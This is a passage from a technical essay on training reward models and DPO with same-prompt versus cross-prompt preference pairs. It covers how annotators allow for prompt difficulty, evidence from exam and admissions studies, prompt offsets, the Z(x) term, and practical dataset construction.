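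Mathematics is a cleaner test because harder questions leave visibly more wrong answers on the page. Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, split a 100-mark GCSE paper into two halves of ten questions each. The 16,345 candidates averaged 30.2 out of 50 on one half and 25.2 on the other, a difference of 5 marks. Again six markers judged 50 pairs each, this time choosing the half-script that was "better based on overall quality". When both had the same mark, they chose the one from the harder half about 80% of the time. They chose the two equally often when the one from the harder half had 3.4 fewer marks (interval 2.4 to 4.3), rather than the 5 fewer that a full allowance for difficulty would give. This makes $k$ about 0.7, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In the easy/hard example, an annotator with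 $k=0.7$ would choose the careful response to the hard prompt 75% of the time, compared with 88% if she made the full allowance.

Benton and colleagues also asked the mathematics judges how they had decided. Some counted correct answers, while others tried to match questions from the two halves by difficulty or by the skills they required. Most used performance on the harder questions near the end of the paper to decide close cases. When asked which half was harder, four of the six judges answered correctly, and another thought the two were about equally hard. One judge found the task difficult and said it would be easier to compare two responses to the same question.

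*Evaluating the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining using comparative judgement* (Benton and Gill, 2021) summarizes the English and mathematics results along with those of a third experiment, in science, where the judges did not even identify which of the two exams was harder. The judges therefore made no useful allowance for difficulty, and may have adjusted in the wrong direction. Benton and Gill suggest that the two science exams differed more in content than the papers in the other experiments. This is only a guess, since there were just three experiments, each in a different subject, but two prompts drawn at random from a chat service will usually have less in common than two science exams.

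### Lenient grades

The exam judges had to work out the difficulty for themselves. People might do better if they were told it. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, tested this with 23 admissions staff at an American university. Each assessed nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants' colleges had average grades of 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6 on the American four-point scale, and each applicant's grade was 0.3 points below the college average, equal to it, or 0.3 above. Swift and colleagues told the staff that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. Every file listed the applicant's grade, the college average and the difference between them.

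The staff then chose four applicants each. The table gives the share who admitted each applicant.

| College average | Applicant 0.3 below average | At average | 0.3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict grading) | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 (lenient grading) | 30% | 91% | 96% |

Applicants who did worse than average at the most lenient college were admitted 30% of the time, and those who did better than average at the strictest college 26% of the time. Moving from the strictest to the most lenient college raised the admission rate by 60 percentage points, and moving from below to above the college average raised it by 58. But the college averages spanned 1.2 grade points and the applicants' deviations from them only 0.6, so a point of leniency counted about half as much as a point of relative performance, which gives $k\approx0.5$. If $k$ were exactly 0.5, the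 first two groups should have had equal chances.

The staff knew that a college's average grade mattered. When asked how important it was compared with the applicant's own grade, they answered on average that the two were about equally important, which is the right weighting if the average is subtracted from the applicant's grade. They may have suspected, despite the instructions, that a college with higher grades was better in some way, but Swift and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain so large an effect.

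In a second experiment, 129 working professionals on an executive course rated airport managers for promotion. Historically, about 85% of flights had left on time at some airports and 70% at others, and each manager had done 5 points worse than their airport's historical rate, the same, or 5 points better. The professionals came much closer to a full correction. A 10-point improvement in a manager's own performance raised the rating by about 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the 15-point advantage of an easy airport raised it by about 0.5, which gives $k\approx0.86$.

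Proportional reductions in late flights could justify only part of the remaining bias. Raising the on-time rate from 85% to 90% eliminates a third of late flights, while raising it from 70% to 75% eliminates only a sixth, so the manager of the more punctual airport may deserve more credit for the same 5 points. But the professionals also rated a manager who let an airport slip from 85% to 80% above one who let an airport slip from 70% to 65%, even though late flights increased proportionally more at the first airport.

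A third experiment ruled out the possibility that the favorable setting was itself a sign of merit. Swift and colleagues recruited people online to bet on contestants in a game of guessing strangers' weights. Three of the six contestants, chosen at random, got credit for a guess within 30 pounds of the truth, and the others only for a guess within 4 pounds. The 156 people in the analysis knew this. They saw every guess beside the true weight, and could win money by picking the contestants who would do best under a common standard. Even so, 81% of their picks were leniently graded contestants. Their picks went on to get 3.56 out of 10 right on average, only slightly below the 3.67 for the three most accurate guessers. The design gives no value for $k$, but people clearly relied on a count of correct answers whose meaning depended on an arbitrary rule.

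Real admissions decisions seemed to allow for difficulty even less than those in the experiments. Swift and colleagues modeled decisions on 17,504 applicants to four selective business schools, controlling for test scores, work experience and the ranking of the applicant's college. An extra grade point in the college average helped an applicant about as much as an extra grade point relative to that average, which is what $k=0$ would look like. However, better colleges also tend to award higher grades, and the controls may not have captured everything that makes a college better. The admissions staff in the first experiment also estimated that they know a college's average for only about 62% of applicants. Another version of the analysis, with interview scores included and half as many applicants, gives a $k$ nearer 0.2.

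### From scripts to model responses

These estimates range from about zero to slightly above one. An annotator comparing model responses differs from all of these judges, probably most importantly in knowing less about the usual standard of response. Each Cambridge judge read 50 scripts from each of the same two papers, so they could learn what pupils typically managed. The admissions staff could see the averages. An annotator normally sees a prompt only once, and in a cross-prompt pair she sees only one response to it, so she has to imagine the others.

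People are not very good at judging difficulty, even in their own field. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites evidence that the results of fewer than ten test-takers can track the true difficulty of exam questions better than expert judgment does. Annotators also face another problem, because a task that is hard for them may be easy for the model. An annotator might be impressed that a response lists the elements of the periodic table in order, which most current models could do easily. She would then be allowing for how hard the task is for people, but the prompt effect depends on what the model usually produces.

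Swift and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to mistake a favorable situation for ability when they were stressed, distracted or busy, and less likely when they felt accountable to others. Annotators often work under time pressure, but the essay judges' speed had no obvious connection with how closely their choices followed the marks. The two quickest judges, who took about a minute and a half per pair, were the most and the least consistent with the marks of the six. With so few judges, we can't conclude much about annotators who spend seconds on each choice.

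Some differences make the annotator's task easier. A short factual answer is easier to take in than ten pages of mathematics, and a developer can state the question more clearly than Bansal and colleagues did. The mathematics judges were asked only to pick the better script "based on overall quality", and still removed about 70% of the difference. Explicitly asking annotators to allow for difficulty might do better, although the admissions staff accepted that principle and applied only half of it. Pairing similar prompts, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, could help by making the prompt effects more alike and, if Benton and Gill's guess about the science exams is right, by making the remaining difference easier to judge.

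Language models now do much of this judging, and, as with people, agreement rates don't show how much they allow for prompt difficulty. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels on 60% of cross-prompt summary pairs and 71% of cross-prompt reply pairs, compared with 63% and 72% for same-prompt pairs. Many values of $k$ could have produced these rates.

The exam method would give a direct answer for both human and AI judges. Programming tasks would suit it because a developer can measure the share of automated tests that each response passes. She could choose two sets of tasks on which one model's average pass rates differ by, say, 20 percentage points. She would then show the judge pairs with one response from each set, without the test results. If the judge prefers each response equally often when the response to the harder task passes 10 percentage points fewer tests, $k$ is 0.5 for those tasks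 and that judge. The result might not carry over to poems or medical advice, which have no automated tests to score them.

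## What a reward model learns from same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs

A developer can train a reward model on same-prompt or cross-prompt pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same training code. The resulting models may still differ considerably, because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the loss when both responses answer the same prompt, but not when they answer different prompts.

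### The offset cancels on same-prompt pairs

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and add a prompt offset $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$. The loss on the pair becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&-\log\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big)\\
&=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+c(x)-c(x)\big)\\
&=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the loss without the offset. In the running example, the careful and sloppy responses score 3 and 1 on the easy prompt and 0 and −2 on the hard one. A reward model that instead scores the hard prompt's responses 7 and 5 fits the same-prompt labels equally well, but ranks both above the easy prompt's responses. More same-prompt labels would not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to a prompt-dependent shift,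 and that no sample size removes such ambiguity.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences between responses to the same prompt. They also produce the same language model if reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model reaches its optimum. An error in the prompt-dependent offset therefore doesn't change that final model or the response that best-of-n selects. It can make training less stable before the optimum, because adding a large number to every score for a prompt makes the updates noisier. Developers usually subtract a baseline to prevent this.

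The offset does cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models. To guard against any single model's errors, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, scored each response with five models and combined the scores, for example by taking the median or minimum. But if each model has its own offset for a prompt, the result may depend mainly on those offsets. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Because the main loss doesn't change with the offset, even a tiny penalty determines the offset and centers the two scores on zero. The careful and sloppy responses would then score +1 and −1 on both prompts. This makes the reward models comparable, but their scores no longer show that one prompt is harder.

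Ratings of single responses do determine the offset. If annotators give the responses to one prompt an average rating of 2 out of 4, a reward model that predicts 3 for all of them has a higher loss than one that predicts 2.

In practice, reward models trained on same-prompt pairs don't have random offsets. Hasanaliyev and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a prompt's average score from a numerical summary of its text. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Among mathematics prompts alone, they explained 19% to 34%. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that the offsets are partly predictable because training sets have many prompts and few responses to each, which may favor a single scale for all prompts, and because responses such as refusals may lose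 on every prompt.

A predictable offset could still be wrong. The average score contains both the true prompt effect and whatever offset training left, and the linear model may be predicting either. Hasanaliyev and colleagues successfully used the predictions to choose between language models, but that choice compares two models' expected scores on the same prompt, so the offset cancels again and the success doesn't show which of the two the linear model predicts.

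### Cross-prompt pairs determine it

If the chosen response answers prompt $x_1$ and the rejected one answers $x_2$, the same offset gives

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)+c(x_1)-c(x_2)\big)$$

When the prompts differ, the difference $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$ remains. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-\hat p)$ with respect to $c(x_1)$ and $+(1-\hat p)$ with respect to $c(x_2)$. Training on each label therefore raises the scores of all responses to the winner's prompt, including ones no annotator has seen, and lowers the scores of all responses to the loser's prompt. Over many pairs, these changes cancel out when the predicted win rates match the real ones.

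Suppose a reward model starts with scores of +1 for careful responses and −1 for sloppy ones on both prompts. It predicts that the careful response to the hard prompt will beat the sloppy response to the easy prompt 88% of the time, but annotators who don't adjust for difficulty choose it only 27% of the time. The reward model can correct this and every other error on these two prompts by raising both scores on the easy prompt by 3 points relative to those on the hard prompt, which is the difference in $m$.

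Learning that difference does not distort the ranking of responses to the same prompt, because $m(x)$ is the same for every response to $x$. Cross-prompt labels alone can even establish that ranking, since the gap between two responses to one prompt can be inferred by comparing each with the same response to another prompt.

Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model's score gaps converge to the true ones. If the comparisons also connect all the prompts, directly or through others, the scores are determined up to one constant for the whole dataset, whereas same-prompt pairs leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model and annotators who all judge on one consistent scale, cross-prompt training gets the order within each prompt right and also learns the prompt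 effect. The order is still right if every annotator removes the same fraction $k$ of the prompt's difficulty, because the reward model then learns $(1-k)\,m(x)$ for each prompt, which cancels within a prompt just as $m(x)$ does.

That is a strong reply to the worry about confounding, and any objection has to show which of the conditions fails.

### Limited data and predictable labels

The proof by Sun and colleagues assumes that the true score is a smooth function of $d$ numbers summarizing the prompt and response. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in a score gap is proportional to $n^{-s/(2(s+d))}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $s$ measures smoothness. With $s=4$ and $d=1000$, ten times as many comparisons lower the bound by about half a percent. The bound covers the worst case, and real reward models learn much faster, so a developer can't use it to estimate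 how many labels are enough.

A simpler calculation shows how much a single label is worth. Let $g$ be the score gap between two responses and $p=\sigma(g)$ the probability that the first one wins. If $g$ increases by a small amount, $p$ increases by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. The outcome of one comparison also varies around $p$, with variance $p(1-p)$. Statisticians define the information in one observation (the Fisher information) as the squared sensitivity divided by the variance:

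$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

With $n$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| Score gap | Higher-scored response wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | about 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |

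The careful response to the easy prompt scores 5 points higher than the sloppy response to the hard one, so almost every annotator will choose it, and the developer could have predicted that before paying anyone. A label at a gap of 3 carries less than a fifth as much information as a label at a gap of 0. Sun and colleagues, whose bound comes from a formula with $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, similarly advise comparing responses whose rewards are relatively close.

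This advice is correct, and so is their seemingly conflicting argument that cross-prompt labels are better because the wider gaps make annotators more accurate. Both can be true because a label that is almost certain to match the true order adds little to what one could have guessed. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a reward model will learn from a set of labels.

By this calculation, a wide gap makes a pair less informative whatever causes it, so a same-prompt pair of a good answer and gibberish is also almost worthless. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that a pair is informative. Two copies of one response have a gap of zero, but every reward model gives them equal scores, so a label on them can't improve any of the model's parameters.

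Cross-prompt pairs are also less informative about response quality, because the reward model must use some of the information to estimate the difference between the prompts. Suppose it has to estimate only that difference and the quality gap between careful and sloppy responses. If the four combinations in the running example are equally common, it takes about 5.2 cross-prompt labels to measure the quality gap as precisely as one same-prompt label on a careful and a sloppy response. It would take two labels even if the prompts were equally easy, because half of the cross-prompt pairs contain responses of equal quality. The 3-point difference in difficulty raises the number to 5.2.

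### Lowering the loss from the prompt alone

The table below shows the lowest average loss that a reward model can reach in the running example, depending on what it uses. Each same-prompt pair compares a careful response with a sloppy one, and the cross-prompt pairs include the four combinations in equal numbers.

| What the scores depend on | Same-prompt pairs | Cross-prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
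| Nothing (always predict 50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prompt only | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Response quality only | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.37 | 0.25 |

A score based only on the prompt is the same for both responses in a same-prompt pair, so it can't predict which one is preferred. On cross-prompt pairs, that score achieves 87% of the possible reduction in loss, while knowing which response was better for its prompt, without knowing the prompts, achieves only 4%.

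The prompt also dominates early in training. When all the scores are still equal, the average push to separate the two prompts is about six times as strong as the push to separate careful responses from sloppy ones. The weaker push remains after the reward model has learned the prompts, so enough training would still teach it about quality, but a developer who stops when the loss levels off might stop too early. Testing on more cross-prompt pairs might not reveal this, because a reward model that always favors the easy prompt is right 91% of the time in this example, even though it would do no better than chance at choosing among responses to the same prompt in best-of-n.

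If part of a reward model's score depends only on the prompt, that part is harmless because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The reward model does more damage if it learns features of responses that correlate with difficulty. For example, responses to hard questions may contain more caveats. Suppose that 80% of responses to the hard prompt and 20% of responses to the easy one have caveats, that caveats don't affect quality, and that all the responses are equally good for their prompts. When exactly one response in a cross-prompt pair has caveats, it answers the hard prompt 94% of the time, so it wins only about 10% of these comparisons. A reward model that relied on caveats alone would deduct 2.2 points for them, even when comparing responses to the same prompt. Given two equally good responses to the same question, it would predict that the one with caveats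 loses 90% of the time.

A reward model that correctly infers difficulty from the prompt reaches a lower loss without the deduction for caveats, so a large and varied dataset should remove the error. With few labels, or with prompts whose difficulty is hard to recognize, part of the deduction could remain. In same-prompt pairs with these responses, the ones with caveats would win half the time, so training would not teach the reward model to penalize caveats.

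An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues illustrates why deductions of this kind matter more than offsets. They subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and used the result to train a small language model. The language model's responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Length differs among the responses to a single prompt, so penalizing it changes which responses reinforcement learning favors, which an offset can't do.

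### Annotators who allow for difficulty unevenly

Unlimited data would correct the errors in the caveats example. It would not correct errors that come from annotators who use no consistent scale.

Uneven allowances can be harmless. If annotators allow for all of one prompt's difficulty but only half of another's, each prompt still has a single effective $m$, which cancels. If some annotators allow for more than others, but the amount doesn't depend on the response, the better of two responses to a prompt still wins more often against any given opponent. The estimated order can therefore still be right, although the estimated gaps may be wrong.

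The order of the two responses to the hard prompt can reverse when the allowance for difficulty depends on the response. Suppose the sloppy response opens by remarking how difficult the question is, and the careful one doesn't mention it. Annotators add back the full 3 points for the sloppy response and nothing for the careful one, which gives them effective scores of 1 and 0. Against the sloppy response to the easy prompt, which also scores 1, the sloppy response to the hard prompt wins 50% of the time and the careful one 27%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score the sloppy response to the hard prompt above the careful one, and more labels of this kind won't correct the error. An annotator who compared the two responses side by side would have no difference in difficulty to allow for, whatever either response said about it.

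How much annotators allow for prompt difficulty can also depend on which prompts are paired. In the exam experiments, the mathematics judges removed about 70% of the difference between two half-papers, while the science judges made no useful allowance. Annotators might fully correct for difficulty between two mathematics prompts but not between a mathematics prompt and a history prompt. With equally good responses, their comparisons might then put an easy mathematics prompt 1.5 points above a history prompt, and the history prompt 1.5 points above a hard mathematics prompt. These results imply a 3-point gap between the two mathematics prompts, but the annotators rate them equal when comparing them directly. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the reward model's scores will be a compromise, and their errors can favor one response over another on the same prompt if the two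 were compared with responses to different prompts.

We have no measurements of how often annotators of language model responses do either of these things. The exam results make some unevenness between subjects plausible, but those judges compared whole scripts, and nobody tested whether a remark about difficulty earned extra credit.

### Direct Preference Optimization and the Z(x) term

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. DPO also removes the reinforcement learning stage, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this change with making training simpler and more stable. DPO still has an implicit reward function, where the prompt effect reappears in a different form.

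The derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a language model responds to $x$ with $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

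It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. The results would not generally sum to one, so $Z(x)$, the sum over all responses of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divides them. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term measures how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to give this response. The second depends only on the prompt. For two responses to one prompt, the difference in reward is

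$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

because $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. This is what makes DPO practical. Nobody can sum over every possible response to compute $Z(x)$, and with same-prompt pairs nobody has to. For responses to two different prompts, the difference in reward also contains

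$$\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$$

This quantity is closely related to the difference in the prompt effect. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it is high for prompts that the reference model answers well. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean $m(x)$ and variance $s^2(x)$, then

$$\beta\log Z(x)=m(x)+\frac{s^2(x)}{2\beta}$$

Dropping the term for a cross-prompt pair therefore assumes that this sum is the same for both prompts. Equally difficult prompts have the same sum only if their responses also vary by the same amount. The responses in the running example do vary by the same amount, and if the reference model gives careful and sloppy responses equally often, the two values of $\beta\log Z$ differ by 3, as the prompt effects do.

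The mistake does more direct damage here than a wrong offset does in a reward model. A reward model can raise both responses to the easy prompt by 3 points without changing their order, but a language model can't make every response to a prompt more likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose that $\beta=1$, that the careful and sloppy responses are the only ones possible, and that the reference model gives each half the time. Correct training would produce a model that gives the careful response 88% of the time on both prompts. If the developer trains on the four cross-prompt combinations and drops the $Z$ terms, the loss is lowest when the model gives the careful response 98% of the time on the hard prompt and only 58% on the easy one. The model still favors the careful response on both prompts, but the difference in difficulty has distorted how strongly. Real models have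 many other responses to move probability to or from, so the distortion could take other forms.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, extend DPO to pairs from different prompts and acknowledge this problem. They include both $Z$ terms in their definition of the reward difference, then drop them from the loss because they are difficult to estimate. They argue that $Z(x_1)$ and $Z(x_2)$ should be about equal when the prompts are similar, and that their method gives dissimilar pairs less weight. The appendix that makes this argument has $Z$ where the derivation gives $\log Z$, so its formula misstates the size of the error. In their list of limitations, they state the assumption more strongly, saying that $Z(x)$ is constant across all prompts, and suggest that a neural network might learn to estimate $Z(x)$.

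Prompts with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. A request to prove that $a^4+b^4=c^4$ has no solution in positive whole numbers differs by only a few characters from a request to prove the same for every exponent above 2. The first proof fits on a page, but mathematicians did not find the second until the 1990s. A method that weights comparisons by how similar the prompts' text is would probably give a high weight to a comparison between responses to these two prompts.

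## Building same-prompt pairs

Using the same prompt for both responses avoids having to judge whether two prompts are similar enough to compare. The developer saves the full prompt, including the system instruction and all earlier turns, and samples two or more responses to exactly that text. An annotator sees the responses in random order and chooses the better one. The developer then puts all comparisons from the same prompt in either the training set or the test set. Those in the training set also go in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the reward model's parameters.

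Random order matters because annotators may favor a position. In the human labels of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the second response won 41.6% of comparisons, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were ties after the annotators' verdicts were averaged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, or that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. Randomizing the order would rule out the second explanation. If the responses were equally good on average, the imbalance amounts to a bonus of about 0.13 points for coming second, which is small compared with the 2-point gap between the careful and sloppy responses in the running example. AI judges can have much larger position biases, and Wang and colleagues cite biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models in 2023.

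When a prompt has more than two responses, developers usually put all its pairs in one batch and average their losses. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but these pairs overlap heavily. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them provides no more information than about 19 independent yes-or-no answers. Lambert explains that scattering the pairs over many batches makes the reward model overfit, learning the particular responses instead of what makes a response good. Averaging the losses also prevents a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

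The split between training and test data matters for a similar reason. If an annotator ranked A above B and B above C, a reward model trained on those two comparisons will probably rank A above C, even if it has learned nothing that helps on a new prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a further precaution with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They kept all of a user's prompts on one side of the split and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, so variants of one request were less likely to end up on both sides.

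### Blocking and matched pairs

Statisticians call this design blocking. An agronomist comparing two varieties of wheat sows both in every field and compares the yields within each field, because soil usually varies more between fields than within one. Each field is a block, as each prompt is in preference data. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, the blocks are "incomplete" because a judge who compares two items at a time sees only part of the full set.

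Medical researchers use the same idea when they match each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same neighborhood. They can then estimate the effect of a factor such as smoking without estimating the effect of age or neighborhood. Their method, conditional logistic regression, gives the Bradley-Terry formula for these pairs.

To see this, return to users who click "thumbs up" with probability $\sigma(r)$. The odds of a thumbs up, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no thumbs up, are $e^{r}$. Suppose two responses to one prompt each get an independent rating, and set aside the cases where both get a thumbs up or neither does. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two probabilities, the odds that the remaining thumbs up belongs to the first response are

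$$\frac{P_1(1-P_2)}{P_2(1-P_1)}=\frac{e^{m(x)+q(x,y_1)}}{e^{m(x)+q(x,y_2)}}=e^{\,q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)}$$

The prompt effect $m(x)$ cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. In the running example, users give a thumbs up to 95% of careful and 73% of sloppy responses on the easy prompt, and to 50% and 12% on the hard one. When exactly one response in a pair gets a thumbs up, it is the careful one 88% of the time on either prompt.

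Discarding pairs with tied ratings wastes data, because the two responses to the easy prompt get the same rating 71% of the time. An annotator who has to choose between the two responses side by side gives a usable label every time.

Keeping all the ratings and fitting a separate $m$ for each prompt gives the wrong answer when each prompt has only two ratings, however many prompts there are. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the gap between careful and sloppy responses at 4 points when it is 2. Each new prompt adds another $m$ to estimate from just two ratings, so the errors never average out. The conditional method avoids this because it never estimates $m$.

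Blocking removes only what the two responses share. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that a prompt feature cancels out of the comparison if it adds the same amount to both scores, but argue that prompts rarely work that way. For example, a good summary should be more concise than a good piece of creative writing, so the type of task changes how much a given length helps or hurts. In the notation used here, that effect belongs to $q$, and the reward model still needs the prompt to estimate it correctly.

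### From Reddit summaries to current datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used same-prompt pairs to train models that summarize Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers collected summaries from several sources, including the model in training, earlier models and the post's author. Annotators saw two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and the researchers held out about 5% of the posts for validation.

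After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but leaves each post's offset undetermined. The undetermined offsets did no harm in the reinforcement learning that followed. They evaluated their models by how often people preferred a model's summary to the human-written one for the same post.

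Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the design from a single task, summarizing Reddit posts, to about 33,000 prompts for tasks ranging from creative writing and brainstorming to classification. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's models. They probably differed much more in difficulty than requests to summarize a post, so comparing responses to the same prompt removed a larger source of confounding. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, enough for between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

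HelpSteer2-Preference has a similar design with fewer responses and more annotators. Three to five people independently judge two responses to each prompt on a six-step scale without ties. They can reject both responses as too poor to compare, and they write a justification for their choice. Lambert calls it and its successor HelpSteer3-Preference, both from NVIDIA, the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. He notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so public evidence about current practice is limited.

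Developers also build same-prompt pairs without human labelers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They then trained a language model on these pairs with DPO.

### Pairs from votes and ratings

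A developer can also build same-prompt pairs from judgments that people made for another purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, contrast datasets of model-written responses with the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose pairs come from Reddit users. Each SHP pair contains two comments on the same post, and the one with the higher vote score counts as preferred. Pairing comments within a post removes the effect of some posts being seen by more people than others, which would badly distort a comparison of votes across posts.

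Pairing comments on the same post doesn't remove differences in how long each comment was visible. An early comment can collect more votes simply because more people saw it. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first.

Under this rule, the preferred comment is practically always the later one, so anything typical of later comments will look like something readers prefer. If people who comment late tend to write more, preferred comments will tend to be longer even if readers don't care about length. A developer could check for this by comparing early and late comments in the full set of posts, before the rule removes any pairs.

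Same-prompt pairs can also be built from ratings of single responses. Lambert describes a method used with UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, that pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. But ratings are coarse. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response for helpfulness before choosing between the two. When the ratings were equal, they still favored one response in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that preferences calculated from ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

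### Mismatches that are easy to miss

Two responses in the same dataset row can answer different prompts, typically because the dataset stores only the user's last message.

For example, suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant, and only one has a system instruction to answer in a single sentence. An annotator who sees only the user's question will probably prefer the fuller response, even though the short one followed its prompt. If the two versions also use different language models, the label reflects both the model and the instruction, and collecting more labels from this comparison won't separate their effects.

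Conversation histories can differ too. Lambert notes that when annotators judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen response. The developer can then sample both new responses from that shared history to form a same-prompt pair. If she instead compares the fifth replies from two separate conversations, the requests can differ even when the last message is identical. For example, "Now fix the last bug" may refer to a typing error in one conversation and a design flaw in the other.

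A model that searches the web or retrieves documents may get different material on each attempt. Suppose a useful page adds 2 points to any response that uses it. If only the sloppy response's search finds the page, the two responses score equally and each wins half the time. If each search has an independent 50% chance of finding the page, the careful response wins 81% of the time, compared with 88% when both have the same material.

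A developer who wants to measure how well a model writes from sources should give both attempts the same search results. If she wants to measure how well it does research, each attempt should run its own searches, because choosing good queries is part of the response. Both attempts should still search the same stored copy of the web, so that changes to pages between attempts don't affect the comparison.

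Software may also insert the date, a user's saved preferences or a shortened version of a long conversation into the prompt. The safest check is to save the exact text the model received for each response and compare the two texts character by character. Two prompts can share a long template and differ only in the document at the end, so looking for a long shared opening, as Ouyang and colleagues did to find near-duplicates, isn't enough.

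### Two hidden instructions, one shared prompt

Some methods deliberately generate the two responses from different prompts. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), by Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), makes two versions of a user's prompt, one with a hint that the response should be, for example, harmless and the other with a hint that it should be harmful. A language model responds to each version. The researchers then remove the hints, label the response to the first version as preferred without asking a judge, and train a reward model on both as responses to the original prompt.

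The language model received a different text for each response, so these are not strictly same-prompt pairs. The prompt effect still cancels because the reward model scores both responses under the same prompt. In experimental design terms, the hint is the treatment and the user's prompt is the block.

The label records which hint the model received, and it matches quality only if the hint worked as intended. If the language model produces nothing harmful under either hint, both responses may be equally harmless and the label is arbitrary. A hint can also change features other than harmfulness. If responses written under the "harmful" hint are shorter, the reward model may learn to penalize short responses.

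Lambert describes a related method for teaching models to follow precise instructions. He asks GPT-4.5 twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the constraint that every sentence must start with the letter g. The constrained poem becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one. Lambert remarks that the unconstrained poem was also worse, so the label reflects quality as well as the constraint.

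Here the shared prompt has to include the constraint. Without it, the reward model would learn that poems about goldfish are better when every sentence starts with g. RLCD has to remove its hints from the shared prompt, because a harmful response to a prompt that asks for harm follows the prompt. The two cases differ because developers want harmless responses to every prompt, while sentences starting with g are better only if the user asked for them.

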